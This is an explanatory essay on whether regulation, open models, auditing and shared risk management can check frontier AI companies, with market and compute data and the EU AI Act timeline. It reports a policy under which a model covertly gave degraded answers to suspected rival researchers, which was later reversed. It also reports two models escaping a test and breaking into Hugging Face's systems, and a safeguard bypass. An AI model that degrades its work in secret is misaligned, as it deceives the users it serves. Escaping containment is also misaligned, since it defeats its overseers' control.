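# Can regulation alone constrain the companies that control frontier AI? The case for open models, auditing and shared risk management

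## The question and its terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks for a user. A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and sell access to them. These dominant developers decide who may use the models, at what price and with what safeguards. Governments have begun to write laws for these companies. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

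Many software developers and academics argue that such laws cannot constrain AI companies on their own. They say statutes are slow, because a legislature can take years to pass a rule and phase it in, while developers release new models every few months. They also say statutes are reactive, because legislators write them for products and harms they have already seen, and hard to enforce, because the companies know far more about their models than their regulators do. They conclude that three other checks are needed as well. The first is open development, in which developers publish models so that outsiders can run, study and change them. The second is independent auditing, in which a body with access to non-public information examines a developer's claims and practices. The third is collaborative risk management, in which developers share what they know about dangers and agree on ways to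 handle them.

The three charges are separate, since a rule that a parliament rushes through after an accident is quick but still reactive. Even if all three are true, they don't prove the argument, because the alternatives could still be slower, easier to evade, or useless without a statute behind them. Auditing is the obvious example. In June 2026, Asawa and Gonzalez complained in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that private laboratories still decide which evaluators get access, when, to what, and how much of the result the public sees. Under those conditions, auditing may depend on a law more than it can replace one.

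### Which kind of rule

People use "regulation" for several instruments. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it binds companies until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a president's instruction to government agencies. It needs no vote, and a successor can revoke it. A voluntary code is a set of commitments that companies choose to accept, like those the White House secured from seven AI companies in 2023. Competition law is the general law against cartels, harmful mergers and abuse of market power, and authorities can apply it to AI companies without new AI legislation.

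The criticism that regulation is slow applies mainly to statutes. In June 2026 the US government used a directive, with no new legislation, to bar foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) feared that more such actions might follow. Asawa and Gonzalez thought the ban hurt the economy and had little clear safety benefit, so acting quickly was not much of an advantage in this case.

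Saying that regulation is not enough is also different from saying that it is unnecessary, though the two claims are easily confused. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, came close to the second, stronger claim when he said, "I would much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries." Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes him and disagrees. Its author accepts that AI is difficult to regulate but rejects self-regulation because of the digital platforms' record over the previous 20 years.

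Many advocates of openness hold only the weaker claim. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that rules made in the name of safety could centralise power, yet it supports the AI Act's approach of regulating high-risk applications. A 2024 essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute, calls for open-source AI, proportional regulation and public investment together. The essay objects specifically to licensing, which would require a company to get permission to develop a model at all, on the grounds that large companies could meet the conditions and small ones could not.

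### Weights, services and downloads

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The developer's software runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights. When training ends, the weights are a set of files. Anyone with the files and the necessary hardware can run the model and train it further to change how it behaves.

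The files of a closed model stay on the servers of the developer or a licensed host. A user's question goes to the server, where the model produces an answer and sends it back. The company can therefore filter what passes through, raise the price, substitute another version or cut a customer off. *Owners, not renters*, a strategy statement from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, compares this to having a landlord who can change the terms at any time. It acknowledges that people rent anyway because a closed service lets a programmer build a working prototype in minutes, with hardware, safeguards and billing included, while the open equivalents are scattered across dozens of projects that rarely fit together.

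An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A downloaded copy runs on the user's own machines, does not have to send anything back to the developer, and keeps working even if the developer later withdraws the model. This independence is also the main danger. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending such models, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

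As a middle case, users who lack the hardware can pay a hosting company to run open weights for them. They are still customers of a service, but if the host raises its prices, they can use the same model through another host.

### Open-weight and open-source

Open-source AI asks for more than a download. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a definition for AI as well. It grants everyone four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must release three things:

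- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The data is the contested part. Developers must share what they legally can, but they may withhold material such as medical records if they describe it in detail. The Open Source Initiative argues in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data.

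Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, which come mostly from research groups, passed. Llama 2 from Meta, Grok from X, Phi-2 from Microsoft and Mixtral from the French company Mistral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms. So some of the best-known "open" models at the time were only open-weight. The definition contains no safety conditions, and because it protects use for any purpose, a licence that forbids dangerous uses would not meet it.

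How much the difference between open weights and open source matters depends on what openness is for. Weights are enough for a customer who wants to escape a price rise or a refusal. They are much less useful to someone who wants to know how a model came to behave as it does. The Open Source Initiative points out that without the training code and data, auditors cannot reproduce the process or find where a bias entered. The World Economic Forum's *Why protecting an open AI ecosystem should be a cornerstone* (2024) credits openness with making auditing accessible to experts around the world, but that is only partly true for most open-weight models. People often use the two terms interchangeably, and Lambert and Xu themselves write of open-source AI that comes "mostly in the form of open weight models". Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, objects that this gives open weights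 the reputation of open source, which is the stronger standard.

### Four powers

"Power" in this debate covers at least four abilities, and a check that works on one may do nothing about another.

A dominant developer may be able to set prices. Lambert and Xu call Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and say that many startups cannot afford the "monopoly-level premium" they charge. High prices alone do not prove that a company has this power, because costs are high too. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions. The better test is whether a company could raise its prices and keep its customers, which depends on their alternatives.

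A company that controls a model may also refuse access to it or quietly make the service worse. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that allowed its product to give worse answers, without saying so, to users who appeared to be training a competing system. Researchers protested and the company reversed course. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make the decision. A government can also use a company's control over access. The June directive could work because customers reached Anthropic's models through services that Anthropic could close to them. Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, reports that the suspension unnerved governments and companies around the world. Neither a company nor a government can cut off access in this way to weights that people have already downloaded.

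Some of a developer's most important decisions never reach a customer, including how safely it builds its models and how it uses them internally. Some of these models are never released, and they may already be writing the company's code and doing part of its research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes its central request, that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for a slowdown if one ever becomes necessary. The signatories worry that competition pushes each company to automate its research faster than is safe. A customer who leaves for an open model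 does not directly change these decisions, and stiffer competition could increase the pressure. Open development therefore looks weaker as a check on this power than on the other three.

The last is influence over the rules, which comes partly from ordinary lobbying and partly from expertise. Asawa and Gonzalez observe that almost everyone with close knowledge of frontier models works for the companies that make them, so policymakers have to take advice from the firms they mean to regulate. Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape rules or their enforcement to suit themselves. It gives critics a reason besides slowness to distrust statutes, because a law could arrive promptly, work as written and still entrench the companies that helped to draft it. Companies other than the dominant developers also lobby. Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, and the investment firm Andreessen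 Horowitz both signed the letter defending open weights.

### Who holds which position

The best-known advocate of openness is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that he told a United Nations meeting in June 2026 that open-source platforms were the only way to avoid control by a few American and Chinese companies. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish and download models. Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026) recounts how he argued for openness at the UN Security Council in September. His company's independence is now in question because, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia : Hugging Face défend l’IA open source* (2026), Nvidia is due to buy it for $12.93 billion. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, and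 Mozilla belong to the same camp. Its members resist restrictions on release but want government support. The open-weights letter asks for wider access to compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs models) and for investment in shared training assets, and Surman welcomes public procurement that favours open source.

Others put binding regulation first. An essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, calls for regulation "with teeth": government approval before any large-scale deployment, mandatory independent audits, and strong liability laws. Under this proposal the law requires audits, so regulation and auditing are not alternatives. Supporters of binding regulation disagree about open models. Tech Policy Press' *How to Regulate Unsecured Open-Source AI* agrees that no single gatekeeper should control the technology but calls for tiered rules on open releases too.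 In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves such models, wants the law to halt frontier development and sees no need to ban open weights.

A third group doubts that openness affects corporate power. It includes the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded it and is now president of the foundation behind the Signal messaging app. In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) makes a similar argument about the two letters of July 2026. He argues that one would embed AI more deeply in the economy, and that the other could make the frontier companies indispensable to writing the rules meant to restrain them.

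The companies do not divide neatly into camps. According to Willison, OpenAI signed the open-weights letter late, and its chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed "Pacing the Frontier", but Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. In a published statement of its own position, the company warned about misuse and denied that it had ever advocated a ban.

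Finally, some people want several checks at once. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that the United States needs both open and closed models. Konwinski proposes a research commons that would give scientists outside the companies frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. Asawa and Gonzalez want well-funded public-interest institutions that would share knowledge responsibly, avoiding both secrecy and unrestricted release, and advise governments. They admit that the frontier laboratories arguably set out to do much the same thing, until the cost of the research led them to adopt for-profit structures.

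## Why a few companies control frontier AI

The cost of research is also a large part of why there are so few frontier laboratories. To sell a frontier model, a company needs chips, data centres, a trained model and a way to reach customers. Different companies lead in each of these areas, but they own stakes in one another and have signed multi-year supply contracts.

### From chips to users

Nvidia chips provide most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips between 2023 and 2025. Google also designs its own chips, called TPUs, with the chipmaker Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined capacity equalled that of 2 million Nvidia H100s (the chip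 that analysts use as a unit of compute), double the previous quarter's.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's five big customers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google owned the most because of its TPUs. Few other companies could afford to build on this scale. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion.

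OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they train on. They rent it, mostly from these same companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer was using at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents:

- OpenAI, 1.74 million
- Google DeepMind, 1.58 million
- Anthropic, 1.19 million
- Meta, 1.0 million
- SpaceXAI (formerly Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX), 0.62 million

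The ranking at the top is uncertain, because DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Epoch AI also thinks most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. The developers therefore do not control the supply of compute, which the cloud companies hold and rent to customers they choose.

The developers reach users in different ways. OpenAI serves around a billion people, many of them through ChatGPT. Google and Meta could offer AI to people who already used their products. Google has put its Gemini models into its search engine, and Meta has put AI into Facebook and Instagram, as von Thun and Hanley of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, point out in *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which bring in about 80% of its revenue, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking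 to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Some of the money comes through other software firms. When a customer pays $100 for the coding tool Cursor, roughly $60 goes to Anthropic or OpenAI, and roughly $30 ends up with a cloud company, according to *The Shape of The AI Economy*, Business Engineer's summary of a market report.

Anthropic is the clearest case of how the layers connect. Google competes with it, sells it compute and owns roughly 14% of it, with a contractual cap of 15% (Fortune, 2026). Amazon does not disclose its stake, which estimates put in the mid-to-high teens. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years, and Amazon resells Anthropic's models to its own corporate customers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets targets for delivering compute. Anthropic even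 rents compute from SpaceX, the owner of SpaceXAI, and pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to a summary of SpaceX's prospectus in the newsletter AI to ROI (2026).

Microsoft has been OpenAI's main partner and invested $13 billion in the company. In the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a Microsoft executive testified that the partnership had cost more than $100 billion in all. Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Losing* takes most of that to be spending on infrastructure.

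Von Thun and Hanley argue that the technology giants use such deals to co-opt promising start-ups. They are partly right, because a newcomer without a cloud company behind it would struggle to pay for a frontier model. But the investors do not fully control the developers. Amazon's $8 billion of convertible notes are converting into non-voting shares, and Anthropic has spread its contracts over several suppliers, which makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms.

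### Fixed costs and volume

Suppose a model costs F to develop, however many requests it answers, and each request costs c in chips and electricity. A company that answers q requests spends F + cq in total, or an average of F/q + c per request. As q grows, F/q shrinks towards zero and the average cost falls towards c. The company that answers the most requests therefore has the lowest average cost, provided that its rivals face the same F and c.

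F is much larger than the cost of the training run that produces the finished model. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's database to estimate that the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. But Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, generating training data, and other research. A rival that wanted to reach the frontier independently would also have to pay for many failed experiments.

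Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers, and had revenue of $4.5 billion. If one unit is the amount of usage that customers bought for $1, Anthropic sold 4.5 billion units and spent $0.60 serving each one. The table uses these figures for a rough comparison between Anthropic and three imaginary sellers with the same serving cost per unit.

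| Seller | F | Units sold (q) | F/q | Average cost (F/q + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small seller at the frontier | $4.1bn | 0.45bn | $9.11 | $9.71 |
| Anthropic in 2025 | $4.1bn | 4.5bn | $0.91 | $1.51 |
| Large seller at the frontier | $4.1bn | 45bn | $0.09 | $0.69 |
| Small seller behind the frontier | $0.141bn | 0.45bn | $0.31 | $0.91 |

At a price of $1, the large seller makes 31 cents on each unit and the small frontier seller loses $8.71 on each. Anthropic lost 51 cents a unit before salaries and other costs. To break even on compute, it needed to sell 10.25 billion units (F divided by the 40 cents left after serving each one), more than twice what it sold. So anyone entering at the frontier needs investors willing to cover years of losses, and the cloud companies are among the few that can.

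The last row, by contrast, uses the $141 million that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent on research compute in a year. With an F that low, a small company could cover its compute costs at the same $1 price. Denain and Wu explain that a company behind the frontier might keep F down by reading published research, studying how the leading models behave, training on their outputs, or learning from someone else's success that an idea is worth trying. If so, followers should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax spent 22.6% on final runs, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai, another Chinese company, spent only 12.3%. With three companies to compare, the evidence is inconclusive. A follower also probably couldn't charge the full $1, since its model is worse. Still, the example suggests that scale protects the leaders much less against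 imitators than against companies that try to match them at the frontier.

Scale has not made the leaders reliably profitable. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an operating loss, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). One reason is that developers have to pay F again for each new model, and each model faces newer competitors within months. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, for both research and serving, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

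The value of c also changes when chips are scarce. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the leading companies were rationing their services in April. OpenAI dropped its video model, Sora, partly to free up compute, and set daily limits for some subscribers, while Anthropic metered use at peak hours. More customers then meant queues and limits, at least until new data centres opened.

### Data, staff and faster research

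Large developers have other advantages that the formula leaves out, including data from use. People who correct a bad answer or abandon a task show the developer where its model fails, and a service with a billion users collects far more of these signals than one with a million. Outsiders can't easily judge how much this data is worth. Competitors can also gain some of the benefit by using a developer's model and learning from it. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose.

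Skilled researchers are expensive as well. In a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of development costs. By May 2026 Anthropic was earning roughly $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any technology company on the Forbes list of the 2,000 largest public companies. A university or a small start-up can hardly outbid them for researchers.

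The advantage that worries critics most is AI that speeds up AI research. A developer can use its best model to help build the next one before selling access to it, and if the model helps enough, the developer's lead grows. OpenAI's researchers use such tools heavily. The value of their coding-agent use, at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month in the autumn of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That measures how much they use the tools, not how much faster they make discoveries. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its newest models reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. A 50% speed-up would be consistent with that statement and would still matter a great deal when leads last months.

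### How concentrated the market is

Generative AI revenue is very concentrated. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at more than $40 billion a year in August 2026 and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion by the end of July. These are run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. Estimates of the whole generative AI market at the time ranged from $175 billion to nearly $200 billion, so the two companies took between half and three-fifths of it. The latest available figures put every other dedicated model developer below $1 billion. This excludes Google and Meta, which build models inside much larger businesses. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

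Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a similar total in his review of 18 months of forecasts. Professional-grade forecasters had expected the two companies to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had already reached $100 billion in July. He takes the number from Epoch AI's database, so it doesn't independently confirm You and Bye's. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, is a better check. The split between the two companies is less certain than the total. When a customer buys access through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison.

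Figures for business spending are much less useful. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) found that published estimates differ by a factor of about 40, from $37 billion in a survey of American buyers to $1.478 trillion in a forecast by the consultancy Gartner. The first covers only generative AI in one country, while the second covers the AI market in the broadest sense. A company's share of "enterprise AI" therefore depends almost entirely on which total it is measured against.

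Frontier AI is concentrated in a few companies now, but the leaders may still lose their positions. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's revenue run rate was $1 billion and OpenAI's was several times larger, yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026. Anthropic had ended 2025 with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, so having the most chips was not decisive.

Prices have also fallen fast. Performance that only the most expensive models offered one year tends to cost a small fraction as much the next, and open-weight models push prices down further. This limits what a dominant developer can charge for last year's abilities more than what it can charge for its newest model, which has few substitutes.

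New companies have also managed to enter. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training was Grok-3, released in February 2025 by xAI, which was then less than two years old. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But the threshold is fixed while the frontier advances, so most of those 200 will be behind the frontier. Even xAI, the most successful recent entrant, makes far less from its models than its parent company can earn by supplying a competitor. Its models brought in $475 million in the first quarter of 2026, while the contract to rent compute to Anthropic is worth $3.75 billion a quarter, about eight times as much.

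On balance, the evidence suggests that a few very large companies compete at the frontier, and that their ranking can change quickly although the group itself changes slowly. This competition may be enough to restrain prices, but each company's customers still depend on decisions it can make alone.

### The restriction on rival research

Anthropic made such a decision in June 2026, when it adopted the policy against rival developers that Konwinski criticised. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It had previously held back models of this class because they were so good at finding security flaws in software. The policy against rival developers appeared in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards.

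Willison (2026) preserved the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. It covered requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but less well and with no sign to the user, whereas for dangerous requests about biology or cybersecurity it would openly hand the user over to a weaker model. Anthropic listed three possible ways to weaken the answers: altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity while it worked, and retraining a small part of the model. Some news reports said that Fable 5 secretly switched to an older model, but the original wording ruled that out.

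Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Very few organisations can train a frontier model, so any rule aimed at them will affect little traffic, and the small share does not make the measure negligible. The bigger problem was that nobody outside the company could tell who was affected. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable 5 was degrading its work on running models efficiently, according to The Next Web (2026). When a restriction is hidden, such a user cannot tell whether it was triggered by mistake or the model is simply bad at the task.

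Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from safety specialists and supporters of open models. Nathan Lambert called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought such "secret sabotage" strengthened the charge that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow the frontier down, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. The policy instead let the leading laboratory keep using the model while denying it to the laboratories behind.

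Anthropic said in its defence that it worried about speeding up developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own, and that its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models. Those reasons may be sincere, but they also coincide with the company's commercial interest, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether the stated reasons or the commercial interest mattered more.

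On June 10, Anthropic reversed its decision to hide the safeguard, Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize," the company told the magazine. In a longer statement from its developer account, which Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because it wanted to release the model quickly. It said visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses.

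Anthropic apologized for the secrecy but kept the restriction, which Willison thought it should have dropped. Under the revised system card, a flagged request in the company's apps goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company also justified the restriction on national security grounds, saying it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips.

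Public criticism had worked in about a day, far faster than any statute could. But it worked because Anthropic had published the policy in the system card. Otherwise, researchers would have had little to go on besides disappointing answers.

Two days later the US government issued the directive against foreign users. Anthropic said the order forced it to withdraw Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 from all customers. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) traces the government's alarm to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon was then Anthropic's main cloud supplier, one of its largest shareholders and a reseller of its models. Fable 5 came back on June 30, but Mythos 5 returned only for a group of American organisations that the government had approved.

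## How long it takes to make a binding rule

The US government issued its directive three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The European Union gained the power to fine the developer of such a model more than five years after the first draft of its AI Act. People who call regulation too slow are usually thinking of timetables like the European one, and they draw on two older theories of why law falls behind technology.

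### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that society can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but nobody knows yet which effects will matter. By the time the harm is obvious, companies have invested in the technology and customers depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was an early British commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

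Gary Marchant, an American law professor, described a related difficulty, the pacing problem, in a 2011 book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He attributed it to legislators writing laws as if current technology would stay the same, and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower to respond.

These theories imply different remedies. If pace is the only problem, legislatures should act faster. But if Collingridge is right, legislatures that act faster will know less about what they are regulating and will make more mistakes. He wanted decisions whose errors people could detect early and correct easily, not simply earlier decisions. By his standard, a quick rule that is hard to revise might be worse than a slow one.

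### Five years in Brussels

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and left most others alone. General-purpose models, which can serve any of these uses, did not fit the scheme. The Council, which represents the member governments, settled its negotiating position on December 6, 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023 the negotiators added a separate category for general-purpose models, and that December they reached a deal after three days of talks. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024.

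Most of the EU AI Act's duties did not apply at first. In August 2025, developers of general-purpose models had to start documenting them, summarising their training data and adopting a copyright policy. Those with the most capable models also had to test them and report serious incidents. The Commission could not enforce these duties for another year. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the powers that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, gained on August 2, 2026. The office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to fix or withdraw it, and impose fines. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator as a result.

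The year without enforcement had consequences. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

The high-risk rules have taken even longer. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and August 2027 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Commission proposed amendments, the AI Omnibus, in November 2025 to postpone both dates. Negotiators expected to agree in late April 2026 but disagreed over how to treat those products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendments took effect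 on July 27, six days before the stand-alone rules would have applied. They moved the start dates to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products.

The table counts full months from the original proposal. The last column compares each date with the pace of AI progress, using a measure explained below.

| Stage | Date | Months since proposal | Capability doublings, at 196 days each |
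|---|---|---|---|
| Political agreement | December 9, 2023 | 31 | 4.9 |
| Entry into force | August 1, 2024 | 39 | 6.1 |
| Duties for model developers | August 2, 2025 | 51 | 8.0 |
| Power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | 63 | 9.8 |
| Stand-alone high-risk rules | December 2, 2027 | 79 | 12.3 |
| High-risk rules for products | August 2, 2028 | 87 | 13.6 |

Reaching a deal took only half of the 63 months. The rest went on formal adoption and a two-year phase-in, which the legislators chose so that companies and authorities could prepare. With the same phase-in, negotiating twice as fast would still have meant a total of about four years. Even with this time to prepare, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission by March 2026 that they had set up contact points for supervising the market, which were due by August 2025.

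The 63-month figure also overstates how long the EU took to regulate general-purpose models. That took 44 months from ChatGPT's release, which is still long, but legislators added a new category to a bill that was already halfway through the legislative process.

### Measured against the models

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a widely used measure of AI progress. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert needs, and the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. GPT-4's March 2023 version had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had one of 320 minutes.

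METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Even at the slowest rate, the horizon would double 9.8 times, growing roughly 900-fold, in the 1,929 days between the AI Act's proposal and its enforcement. In the year when developers had duties that nobody could enforce, it would have grown between 3.6-fold and 17-fold, depending on the rate.

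The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are harder than others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By May 2026 METR was also warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the later figures in the table are extrapolations.

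A bigger problem with the comparison is that more capable models don't automatically make a rule obsolete. Rules that contain a technical number go out of date quickly, but a duty to report serious incidents or a ban on using AI for social scoring makes as much sense for a model that can do a week's work as for one that can do three minutes' worth.

### A number that goes out of date

Both the AI Act and SB 53 set thresholds based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. SB 53, California's law, covers models above 10²⁶. Legislators like training compute because a developer can estimate it before training, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until afterward.

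But better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose a model needs C calculations to reach some dangerous level of skill when the law passes, and that the requirement halves every h months. After t months, a new model with the same skill needs only

C × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose a model takes 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, twice the European threshold, and assume for easy arithmetic that the calculations needed to reach the same level of skill halve every 12 months. An equally skilled model would need 10²⁵ calculations after one year, exactly the threshold, and 5 × 10²⁴ after two. Its developer would then no longer automatically owe the extra duties, even though the law hasn't changed and the model is just as dangerous. Developers can also improve a small model by training it on a larger model's answers or by letting it work longer on each question, and a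 threshold based on the original training run may not account for either.

The compute threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch AI's projections imply that most models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will eventually be behind the frontier. California limited this problem by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is, but the revenue test does exempt universities and small start-ups from those duties.

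### Faster laws in the states

California shows that a legislature can move much faster than the EU did. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the most powerful models, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts to propose something workable. The group published its final report on June 17, 2025. On July 9, Wiener expanded another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the expanded bill in September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

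SB 53 took less than six months to become binding, counted from its expanded text. That understates how long California needed, because the bill drew on what the state had learned from the fight over SB 1047. Measured from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024, the process took about 23 months, still little more than a third of the European figure.

California moved quickly, but its bill covered less as a result. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the press release for the July version, lists the bill's main requirements. Large developers had to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with trade secrets removed, and report critical incidents within 15 days. The bill also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. According to the release, it "codifies" commitments that the leading companies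 had already made voluntarily. A law that requires companies to do what they have already promised will usually pass more quickly than one that requires something new.

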